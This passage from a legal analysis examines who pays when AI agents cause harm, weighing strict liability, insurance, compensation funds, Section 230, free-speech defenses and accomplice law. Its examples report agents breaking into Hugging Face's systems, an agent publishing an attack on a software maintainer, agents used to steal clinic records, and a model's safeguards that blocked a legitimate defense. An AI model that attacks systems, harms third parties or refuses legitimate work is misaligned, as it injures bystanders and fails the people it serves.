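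Weil's remedy is to award punitive damages after near misses, meaning smaller accidents that reveal a weakness that could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose the same weakness also has a one-in-20 chance each year of causing an accident with $1 million in damage. If a court awarded $9.9 billion in punitive damages after each such accident, the company would expect to pay another $495 million a year, which makes up the difference, and it would still be solvent when it had to pay. The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of event Weil's proposal targets, because the damage was modest but the failure of control might have been far worse.

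Two legal rules conflict with the proposal. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, which the proposal would not. The US Supreme Court also said in State Farm v. Campbell (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and this one would be 9,900 times the compensation. However, courts may consider the harm that could have happened, which is partly why the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000 in TXO Production v. Alliance Resources (1993).

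Estimating the right award would be harder. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the correct punitive award would be $99 million, not $9.9 billion. A jury would have little evidence for choosing between the two probabilities, and experts on AI risk disagree by at least a factor of 100.

### Benefits the provider does not capture

Ramakrishnan counts Weil among the few defenders of strict liability who have addressed misuse, but rejects Weil's proposal. One of his examples is a model that makes sending email much more efficient, including for someone who spreads malicious software. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay just because its model helped. His main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, while the developer receives only part of the benefit.

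Two hypothetical capabilities show how the objection works and where it fails. Both cause $15 million of harm a year even though the provider takes reasonable care.

| | First capability | Second capability |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit to society | $100 million | $12 million |
| Part the provider earns | $10 million | $12 million |
| Harm despite reasonable care | $15 million | $15 million |
| Provider's result under strict liability | Loses $5 million, so it withdraws the capability | Loses $3 million, so it withdraws the capability |
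| Provider's result under negligence | Earns $10 million, so it keeps the capability | Earns $12 million, so it keeps the capability |
| Society's result if the provider keeps it | Gains $85 million | Loses $3 million |

Strict liability gives the wrong result for the first capability, and negligence gives the wrong result for the second. In theory, a jury could find the provider negligent for offering the second capability at all, since withholding it would cost $12 million and prevent $15 million of harm, but few juries will hear enough evidence to estimate a capability's total value.

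The first example also assumes that the provider cannot raise its prices. If the other $90 million goes to paying customers, the provider could charge them a little over $5 million more and carry on, and they would still be much better off than without the capability. Raising prices doesn't work if the benefits go to people who pay the provider nothing, such as everyone whose browser is safer because Mozilla used an agent to find its flaws. It may also fail if customers can switch to a foreign competitor that American courts cannot easily reach. Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore most convincing for open-weight models, whose providers often charge nothing, and less convincing for a subscription service with few rivals.

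In Powell v. Fall (1880), where sparks from a steam-powered road engine set fire to a haystack, an English judge gave the traditional answer to this objection. He reasoned that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that liability affects many decisions besides whether to release a model. A provider that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine might train its model not to answer questions on the subject. The provider might also stop serving consumers and sell only to businesses, where it would face fewer claims.

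The economist Steven Shavell accepts that some activities benefit people who do not pay for them, but thinks the government should subsidize those activities and keep strict liability. In the example, a $90 million subsidy for the first capability would leave the provider with $85 million after compensating the victims, so the provider would rightly keep it. The second capability has no uncaptured benefits and would get no subsidy, so the provider would rightly drop it. Weil also favors subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes, for the kinds of AI development that benefit other people.

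Ramakrishnan points out that a subsidy would change the provider's decision only if it were paid for offering the first capability specifically. If the government gave the provider $90 million for developing AI in general, the provider could take the money, remove that capability and still save $5 million a year. An agency would therefore have to put a value on thousands of capabilities and revise its figures with each new model. Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators will create such a scheme or that officials could run it well. Until one exists, judges have to choose a liability rule without it.

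A narrower version of strict liability would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and would exclude the email tool. Ramakrishnan asks whether hacking would qualify. An agent that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but the answer is less clear for one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. A judge would have to compare risks and benefits, as judges already do in negligence cases. The benefits may also grow as dangerous abilities spread, because defenders will need models as capable as the attackers'.

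### Proposals for strict liability by statute

A legislature can avoid that problem by drawing the line at the size of the harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development and release of the most advanced models abnormally dangerous. That would settle by statute the questions about sellers and common usage. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

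- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months

The bill covers general-purpose models capable of causing harm on this scale, if the developer has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. Every such developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full loss and could then recover part of it from the others. The bill would not make deployers or users liable, though other laws still could. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by a modified copy.

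Nothing in the bill excludes deliberate misuse. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, uses the example of a model helping to develop a bioweapon, so the bill's drafters evidently had misuse in mind. But the bill covers harm "caused by" a model and never mentions attackers, so a developer would surely argue that the attacker caused the harm. An express rule that a user's crime is no defense would prevent years of litigation.

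Most of the victims discussed so far would get nothing from this bill. The eight deaths at Tumbler Ridge are too few to meet its threshold on their own, and stolen card numbers are probably not property damage. The thresholds count all the deaths and injuries one developer's models cause in a year, so a hundred separate killings could qualify as a catastrophe. But it would be strange for a bereaved family's claim to depend on how many strangers died in other incidents. The bill also doesn't require insurance, which leaves open how a small developer would pay for a billion-dollar disaster.

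A federal proposal, the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is closer to the everyday cases. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for "unintended actions their models take against third-parties." That phrase describes the Hugging Face break-in and the agent that published an attack on a software maintainer. It does not naturally describe an agent that robs a clinic on a user's orders, because the user intended the robbery. The rule would reach such deliberate misuse only if "unintended" meant unintended by the developer. The question of whose intention counts would also arise if a hacker tricked an agent into treating an attack as an authorized test.

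The sponsors put more emphasis on regulation. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the legislation would include civil penalties, which normally go to the government and not to victims, and would let states adopt stronger protections. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

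Two other proposals concern agents in particular. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). If "operators" includes ordinary users, this bill would cover deliberate attackers, whom the law can already punish, so its value to victims would depend on what it required of developers.

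### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability is worth little to a victim if the provider cannot pay. States require drivers to carry liability insurance for this reason, and Weil's longer article proposes something similar for AI developers.

An insurer also has a reason to care about safety. In the earlier example, checking customers whose agents probed other people's networks cost $8 million a year and prevented $20 million in losses. An insurer covering all those losses could offer a provider that ran the check a discount of more than $8 million and still save money. But the insurer would have to be able to verify that the provider was running the check; otherwise, careful and careless providers would pay the same premium.

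Insurance does not create liability, so if the law still required proof of carelessness, the insurer could defeat the clinic's claim with the same arguments the provider would have used. Insurance also might not cover Weil's near-miss awards, because California and New York, among other states, don't let companies insure themselves against punitive damages.

Some insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as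 defamation. These exclusions matter most to a victim when the defendant is a small deployer with few assets.

Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. One weakness in a popular model could affect thousands of businesses in the same week, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Ramakrishnan adds that nobody can list all the ways in which people might misuse a general-purpose model, which makes the risk hard to price. California's Supreme Court gave a similar reason in O'Neil v. Crane (2012) for refusing to hold the makers of sound components liable for dangers in other companies' products. If legislators made insurance compulsory while insurers were refusing to sell it, they would in effect ban the smaller providers. Legislators might have to start with low coverage limits or have the government cover losses above a certain amount.

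### No-fault funds

A compensation fund can pay victims without a finding that anyone was at fault. Congress created one for vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease it prevents, pays for the fund. People with a listed injury that appeared within a set time after vaccination do not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. In return, they must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer, and compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000. Ramakrishnan quotes research by law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits this protection for manufacturers with reviving the vaccine market.

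The fund has been slower than its designers hoped. The law gives adjudicators 240 days to decide a claim, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2014 that most claims had taken multiple years. An AI fund might be slower still, because a stolen card number looks the same whether or not an agent stole it, whereas a doctor's records show who received a vaccine and when. The fund could rely on the provider's logs if the model was hosted, but victims of attacks involving open-weight models would often have no such evidence.

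Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large nuclear reactor must buy the maximum available private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The act limits liability to that total, and Congress decides what to do about any further losses. In the most serious accidents, operators must also give up the defense that a third person's unforeseeable conduct was to blame, a rule that would help the victims of an AI-assisted attack.

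After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers began paying evacuated families' living expenses within days, but lawsuits continued until 2003. The insurers could pay quickly because it was easy to tell who lived nearby, while the later cases depended on whether radiation had made particular people ill. A compensation fund for AI could likewise pay quickly for a hacked hospital's emergency repairs or a stalking victim's move to a safe address, and leave harder questions of causation for later.

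A fund financed by equal contributions does little to make providers careful. Suppose ten providers share the cost of a fund equally, and one of them could spend $4 million to prevent $10 million in harm. Under strict liability, it would take the precaution because doing so would save it $10 million in damages. With a shared fund, its contribution would fall by only $1 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend the $4 million. The nuclear industry has the same problem in principle, but a serious accident costs every operator so much that they watch one another. In 1979, they set up a joint body to inspect one another's plants.

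| | Likely speed of payment | Pressure on the provider to improve safety |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence suit | Years, unless the provider settles | Strong for precautions a plaintiff can identify, weak for the rest |
| Strict liability suit | Faster if causation is clear | Strong, up to the amount the provider can pay |
| Compulsory insurance | Depends on the liability rule, but the money is there | Strong only if premiums reflect precautions |
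| Fund on the vaccine model | Months by design, often years in practice | Weak, because careful and careless companies pay the same tax |
| Pool on the nuclear model | Days for emergency costs, years for disputed injuries | Moderate, because every company pays for a large accident |

A fund could keep more of this pressure by paying the victim first and then suing a careless provider to recover the money. The victim would not have to wait for the lawsuit, and the fund could afford experts that a single clinic could not. It would still need a rule for which victims qualify. Ramakrishnan reasonably questions whether a public scheme should cover only injuries that involve AI. Two people who lose their savings to identical frauds have the same need for money, even if only one of the thieves used an agent. American states already run funds for victims of violent crime, which typically pay medical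 bills and lost wages but not stolen money. Providers could contribute to those, though a general fund would have to cover many losses unrelated to AI.

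## Platform immunity and free speech as defenses

A victim with a strong claim for negligence or defective design can still lose within months of suing. The company may ask the judge to dismiss the case because a federal statute protects online platforms from suits over what other people post, or because the First Amendment protects speech.

### What Section 230 protects

In the mid-1990s, an online service that removed some offensive posts risked liability for the ones it missed, so the safest course was to remove nothing. Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996 partly to end that perverse incentive, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

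Under the main provision, neither a company that runs an online service nor its users may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider." Courts have turned this into a three-part test. A company has a defense if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website or app;
2. the claim rests on information that someone else provided; and
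3. the claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of that information.

The defense overrides most state tort law, but it has no effect on federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

Matthew Herrick's case shows how much the defense can cover. His former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr and sent other users to his home and workplace. Herrick says he contacted Grindr dozens of times without result, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit*. He had closed his account more than a year before the harassment began, so he was not a user at the time. He sued Grindr for negligence and defective design, among other things, because the app had no safety features to stop impersonation.

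The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Herrick's case in *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019). It reasoned that the missing features mattered only because they would have made the fake profiles harder to post or easier to remove, so his claims blamed Grindr for publishing the former boyfriend's words. The claim that Grindr had ignored his complaints also failed, because deciding whether to withdraw content is a publisher's job. The order does not bind later courts, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

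The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in Lemmon v. Snap (2021), which concerned the same Snapchat speed filter that Wentworth Maynard blamed for his injuries. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. One of them had opened the app shortly before the crash to record their speed, and the parents of two of them sued Snap. Snap had built the filter itself and could have removed it without changing anything users had posted. The filter would also have been just as dangerous if nobody had shared pictures taken with it. The court therefore treated Snap as a product designer and refused to apply Section 230.

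Herrick had also complained about design, but the features he wanted would have worked by keeping another person's profiles off the app.

### Whether an agent's output comes from "another"

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore lose the defense by helping to write something, even if a user had the idea. Courts generally ask whether the company contributed to what makes the content unlawful. Grindr had not done so, because it offered the same tools to honest users and to Herrick's former boyfriend.

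Jane Doe's stalker allegedly had GPT-4o write false clinical reports about her. If so, the model composed the reports, though he supplied the grievance. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, thinks it does not protect an AI company in this position. The law firm Crowell & Moring disagrees, comparing a neutral algorithm to a pipe that carries other people's posts. That comparison suits a search engine better than a model that writes a new document on request.

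On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled on Meta's Section 230 defense in two suits by investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. He rejected the defense in Bouck v. Meta, where the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Meta's AI tool to generate text and images for the advertisements. The scammers had inspired the wording, he wrote, but "that language is still the creation of Meta." In Suddeth v. Meta, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he dismissed their case under Section 230. Seeborg is also hearing the Soelberg estate's case against OpenAI.

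According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a Technology & Marketing Law Blog post that describes both rulings, Bouck leaves little protection for anything new that a model writes. But the Bouck plaintiffs lost in June because their argument that Meta helped write the false statements triggered a federal law that bars many state-law suits over false statements about securities. That law would not bar a suit by a stalking victim or a hacked clinic.

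Other AI cases have gone ahead without a ruling on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 in Garcia (Fortune, 2025). In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The host had not used ChatGPT himself. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI under ordinary defamation law. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the defense to generative AI at the dismissal stage. No appeals court appears to have decided the question.

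An early appeal has also become harder to get. Meta and TikTok tried to appeal as soon as a trial judge refused to dismiss claims that their apps harm children. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit, so a company must normally wait for a final judgment before appealing. An AI provider in California that loses its motion to dismiss may therefore have to hand over its records and go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defense. That gives it a reason to settle, and a settlement would leave the law unclear for longer.

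Congress could itself decide whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In 2023, Senator Hawley proposed excluding it. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

### Running code and sending messages

Section 230 fits an agent's actions less well than its words. Suppose the clinic's attacker had written every command himself and the agent had merely run them. The information would have come from someone else, but the clinic's complaint would be that the provider's system broke in and copied patient records, a harm that doesn't depend on anyone reading the commands.

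Courts have already distinguished processing transactions from publishing. In HomeAway v. Santa Monica (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city penalize rental websites for processing bookings of unlicensed homes. The city's rule did not treat the websites as publishers, because they could leave the listings up.

Messages are a mixed case because their effect depends on somebody reading them. The table applies the second and third parts of the test to four actions an agent might take.

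| What the agent does | Did someone else provide the information? | Would the claim treat the provider as a publisher? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails a threat that the user wrote | Yes | Probably |
| Writes and emails a threat after a one-line request | Only the request | Probably |
| Runs an attack program that the user supplied | Yes | Probably not |
| Plans and runs its own attack | Only the goal | No |

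The defense clearly fits only the threat that the user wrote. The Grok images are more like the threat that the agent wrote, because a user supplied an ordinary photograph and Grok allegedly added the degrading content.

A claim that the provider should have warned someone may also survive. In Doe v. Internet Brands (2016), two men used a modeling website to find women, lured them to fake auditions and raped them. The site's owner allegedly knew about the men. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar a victim's claim for failure to warn, because the site could have given a warning without removing or editing anything. The Second Circuit distinguished that case in Herrick, where the harmful content had appeared on the app itself. British Columbia's claim that OpenAI should have called the police resembles the claim in Internet Brands, though the province must still establish that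 OpenAI had a duty to do so.

A newer defense is that the user, not the company, performs an agent's acts. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent logged in to customers' Amazon accounts at their request. The agent sent screenshots from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against the agent because it found that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had violated the federal hacking law or its California counterpart. The judges wrote that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers."

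That reasoning could protect Anthropic from a hacking-law claim over Claude Code, which typically runs on the user's machine and gets its instructions from Anthropic's servers. It would protect a provider less if the provider's own servers contacted the target directly. It would not protect OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI was running the agents itself. The court also left tort claims open (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026), so a clinic could still argue that the provider was careless in helping the user get in.

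### Free speech and instructions for a crime

A provider that can't show that its model's words came from someone else can still argue that the First Amendment protects those words. In Garcia, Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbot wrote. According to the National Law Review, Judge Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

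Even if an agent's output is speech, the First Amendment does not protect all instructions for committing crimes. In 1993, Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his former wife and their disabled son in Maryland. Perry killed them and the boy's nurse, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court let the suit go to trial. The court reasoned that the First Amendment protects people who argue in general terms that crime is justified, but not detailed instructions that a publisher supplies in order to help criminals. Paladin settled in 1999.

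The case is a weaker precedent than its facts suggest. To get an early ruling, Paladin conceded that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book. No AI provider is likely to concede that, and OpenAI can point to its model's refusals as evidence of the opposite. The court also warned that the First Amendment may sometimes forbid liability based only on knowing, or being able to foresee, that someone could misuse information. Providers will quote that warning against negligence claims.

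Paladin, however, sold the same book to everyone, whereas a chatbot answers one person and can consider what that person has already written. If a user has described a plan to kill someone, an answer that improves the plan is more like advice to an accomplice than a published book. The victims of the Florida State shooting need evidence that the conversation revealed such a plan. A question about when the student union is busiest is harmless by itself, and a court would be right to protect the answer unless the rest of the conversation showed why the user was asking.

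In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on wrong advice in *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and that the ideas in a book are not a product under strict liability law. It worried that the threat of such suits would discourage publishers from spreading ideas.

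Winter offers little defense to a provider whose agent gave an attacker working instructions. It is more relevant to the Adams case, where ChatGPT allegedly confirmed a man's false belief that his mother had tried to poison him. OpenAI could argue that it had no more duty to check that statement than Putnam had to check the accuracy of its mushroom book. But Putnam neither wrote nor edited the book, while OpenAI trained the model that composed the answers. Adams's estate also alleges that OpenAI loosened safeguards so that the model stopped challenging false premises, which is different from failing to check a fact.

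The Winter court contrasted the book with a compass and an aeronautical chart, which people use as tools. An agent breaking into a network is closer to the compass than to the book. Similarly, in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did. A rule against carelessly running attacks on clinics would have even less to do with expression than that order did.

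### California's ban on blaming the AI

A provider could also try to blame the agent. AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars one version of this defense in California. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm." The rule also covers deployers and users, so an attacker cannot make that argument either.

AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant may still raise any other defense, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and try to show that someone else was at fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified these points, according to the California Legislature. The law also leaves Section 230 and First Amendment defenses in place, because a state cannot take away a federal defense.

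The software maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post would benefit most from this law. The provider could not defend itself simply by saying that the agent chose to write the post. It could still use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do so. Judges will have to make sure that this argument rests on more than the agent having acted on its own.

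AB 316 changes much less when a person used the agent on purpose. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI would naturally argue that the shooter caused the deaths, and AB 316 expressly lets a defendant present evidence of another person's fault.

### The case for keeping these defenses

Providers' best argument is that if they are liable for every misuse of a general-purpose tool, they will make it refuse lawful users. Mike Masnick makes a similar point about websites in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage. He argues that Section 230 works because it ends weak cases early, and that without it many sites would remove lawful posts to avoid the cost of a lawsuit, even one they would win. He quotes the Ninth Circuit's warning about "death by ten thousand duck-bites."

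An AI provider could respond to lawsuits in the same way, by refusing to help novelists who write about murder and security staff who test their own networks. Something like this has already happened to Hugging Face, when a leading model's safeguards hindered the company's defense against OpenAI's agents.

But negligence law already allows for lawful uses, because a jury can find that a precaution would have burdened honest users too much. Section 230 immunity does not depend on whether the company was careful, so Grindr would have had the same defense even if it had investigated every one of Herrick's complaints. Masnick also assumes that the victim can sue whoever created the content. When a model writes the false report, there may be no other author, and any attacker who gave the order may be impossible to find.

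The objection that litigation is expensive is harder to answer. OpenAI can afford years of lawyers' fees, but a small deployer may have to settle even a weak claim. Judges could reduce that pressure without creating a blanket defense by dismissing complaints that fault a company only for selling a capable agent and allege nothing about what it knew of a particular account.

That solution would revive the problem Congress faced in 1996, because a provider that reviews dangerous conversations would learn facts that victims could use against it. Immunity would let the provider review them without that risk, but would also remove much of its legal reason to act on what it found. Third-party victims would do better if juries treated a deliberate failure to review such conversations as carelessness.

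## Knowingly helping a wrongdoer, and the comparison with export controls

A provider that investigates a suspicious account learns about its customer, and such knowledge matters greatly under two bodies of law. Someone who knowingly and substantially helps another person commit a wrong can be liable for aiding and abetting it. An exporter can break the law by shipping goods to a buyer it knows will misuse them. Aiding and abetting usually requires actual knowledge, whereas negligent entrustment requires only that the supplier had "reason to know."

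Aiding and abetting is harder to prove than negligence, but it can cover victims who lost only money. The claim rests on the attacker's own tort, such as fraud, and the law compensates financial loss from fraud. Someone who lost their savings to a fraudster using an AI agent could therefore recover from a provider that knowingly helped, even where a careless provider would owe nothing.

### The test in Taamneh

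In 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack. The family said the companies knew that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had done too little to remove the group. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

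They started from Halberstam v. Welch (1983). Linda Hamilton kept the books for her partner, the burglar Bernard Welch, and helped him turn stolen goods into respectable wealth. Welch killed a man during a break-in that she did not know about in advance. A federal appeals court still held her liable for the death, because she knew in general that she was helping with some kind of property crime, and violence was a foreseeable risk of it. That case gave the test three elements:

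1. The person the defendant helped committed a wrong that caused an injury.
2. The defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

To decide whether help was substantial, judges consider what kind of act it assisted, how much help the defendant gave, and for how long. They also consider the defendant's state of mind, relationship to the wrongdoer, and presence during the act.

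Alassaf's family met the first two elements but not the third. Courts weigh knowledge and help together, so weak evidence of one calls for strong evidence of the other. The help also needs some connection to the particular attack, and the family did not allege that anyone had planned the shooting on the platforms. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user. The family identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for crime, and the Court thought that even with such a duty, a failure to act so far removed from the attack would not be knowing assistance.

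Victims of an agent's break-in would find it easy to prove the connection between the provider's service and the attack, since the agent carried out the attack and a hosted provider's logs would show it. Proving what the provider knew would be harder. In the hypothetical clinic case, the provider knew in March only that some of its customers were hackers.

### Serving everyone on the same terms

That kind of general knowledge was not enough for liability in Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos. Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers for aiding dealers who supplied drug cartels. Justice Elena Kagan's unanimous opinion, reproduced at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), accepted that such sales happen and that the manufacturers know it. But an ordinary merchant does not become an accomplice just by knowing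 that some buyers will commit crimes. Failing to prevent a crime rarely makes a seller an accomplice either, unless the seller had an independent duty to act.

Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales or named the dealers who made them. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, two steps away from the traffickers, and by Mexico's own account the manufacturers treated honest and crooked dealers alike. A provider whose agents reach attackers only through deployers could also argue that it is too far removed from the wrongdoing.

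Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court upheld in 1943. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Direct Sales sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him discounts on his largest orders and pressed him to buy more, although federal officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The kind of goods mattered too, and LexPlug's *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* summarizes the Court's distinction between tightly restricted morphine and articles of free commerce such as sugar. A general-purpose agent is closer to sugar, though a version with its hacking safeguards removed would be closer to morphine.

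Equal treatment is good evidence of innocence because a seller who treats a criminal like everyone else has shown no wish for the crime to succeed. The evidence is more ambiguous for an agent because, although every subscriber may buy the same service, the agent then makes a plan for one attacker and one target. The provider can reply that the model handles everybody's requests by the same process, like the recommendation algorithms in Taamneh, which the Court regarded as neutral toward the content they recommended. That reply is good evidence about intent, since nobody at the provider chose to help the attacker. But the agent still gave much more help, because spending 23 hours breaking into a company contributes far more to a crime than suggesting a video does. Under Taamneh, the more a defendant helped, the less knowledge the victim has to prove, though the victim must always prove some.

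Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting in its suit against gun makers because Congress has barred most ordinary negligence suits against them. No such statute protects AI providers, so a victim who cannot prove that a provider aided and abetted an attack may still be able to prove negligence.

### What Cox and Cisco change

Two decisions in 2026 made it harder to bring federal claims based on a defendant's knowledge. Cox Communications supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

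In March, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the finding behind that award in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for contributing to customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe. Copyright owners can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to serve the customer is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) points out that the decision upends decades of lower-court rulings that based liability on knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* predicts that it will protect AI companies whose users infringe.

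If the same rule governed break-ins, the provider in the clinic case would win even for May, because it never encouraged burglary and its agent has many lawful uses. But in Cox, Thomas was interpreting copyright law and declining to extend it beyond earlier cases. State judges decide what counts as aiding and abetting a state-law tort, and some require less than Cox does. In Casey v. U.S. Bank (2005), which is more favorable to victims, a California appeals court held that ordinary banking services can be substantial assistance if the bank actually knows they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong.

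Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have relied on ordinary aiding-and-abetting law. She objected that the majority's rule would let an internet company sign up a customer who announced that his last provider had cut him off for piracy, without risking liability. In her view, a court can infer intent when someone knows that harm is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway, as when a person hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone. Cox was not liable under this test because the notices identified only an internet connection, and the pirate might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

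A hosted provider usually knows more than that. It can read the instructions and see which account gave them, and by April the provider in the clinic case had done both. But one break-in does not make a second substantially certain, so the clinic would want evidence that the user was planning to return.

In the other decision, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China's government has outlawed, accused Cisco of designing a surveillance system to help the authorities find and persecute them. They alleged that Cisco's engineers in California built tools to identify Falun Gong members from their internet activity, and that the company's marketing materials promoted the system for the campaign against the group. If those allegations were true, Cisco had done much more to help wrongdoers than the defendants in Taamneh or Cox.

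The plaintiffs still lost. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims for violations of international law under the Alien Tort Statute of 1789. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover aiding and abetting, because the act does not mention it. If a foreign government used an AI agent to track a dissident and then tortured him, he could not sue the provider as an accomplice under either law. The reasoning also affects hacking victims, because the main federal hacking law does not mention aiding and abetting either. A hacked clinic would therefore do better to rely on state tort law. American victims of terrorism are in a better position, because Congress expressly gave them a claim against those who assist an attack.

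### What could make a provider an accomplice

One of those claims survived in a federal appeals court in January 2026. *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited* (Pillard, 2026) concerned drug and medical equipment companies that sold to Iraq's health ministry while a militia, Jaysh al-Mahdi, controlled it. Americans attacked by the militia, and their relatives, alleged that the companies paid bribes of about 20% of each contract and added free goods, which the militia sold to pay for attacks. Armed fighters and slogans calling for death to America were in plain view at the headquarters where the companies' agents finalized contracts.

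The companies argued that nobody could trace a particular bribe to a particular attack. Judge Cornelia Pillard answered that Taamneh does not require that link. She relied on a statement in Taamneh that a supplier of routine services can be liable if it provides them "in an unusual way." The court assumed the allegations were true. In August the companies asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

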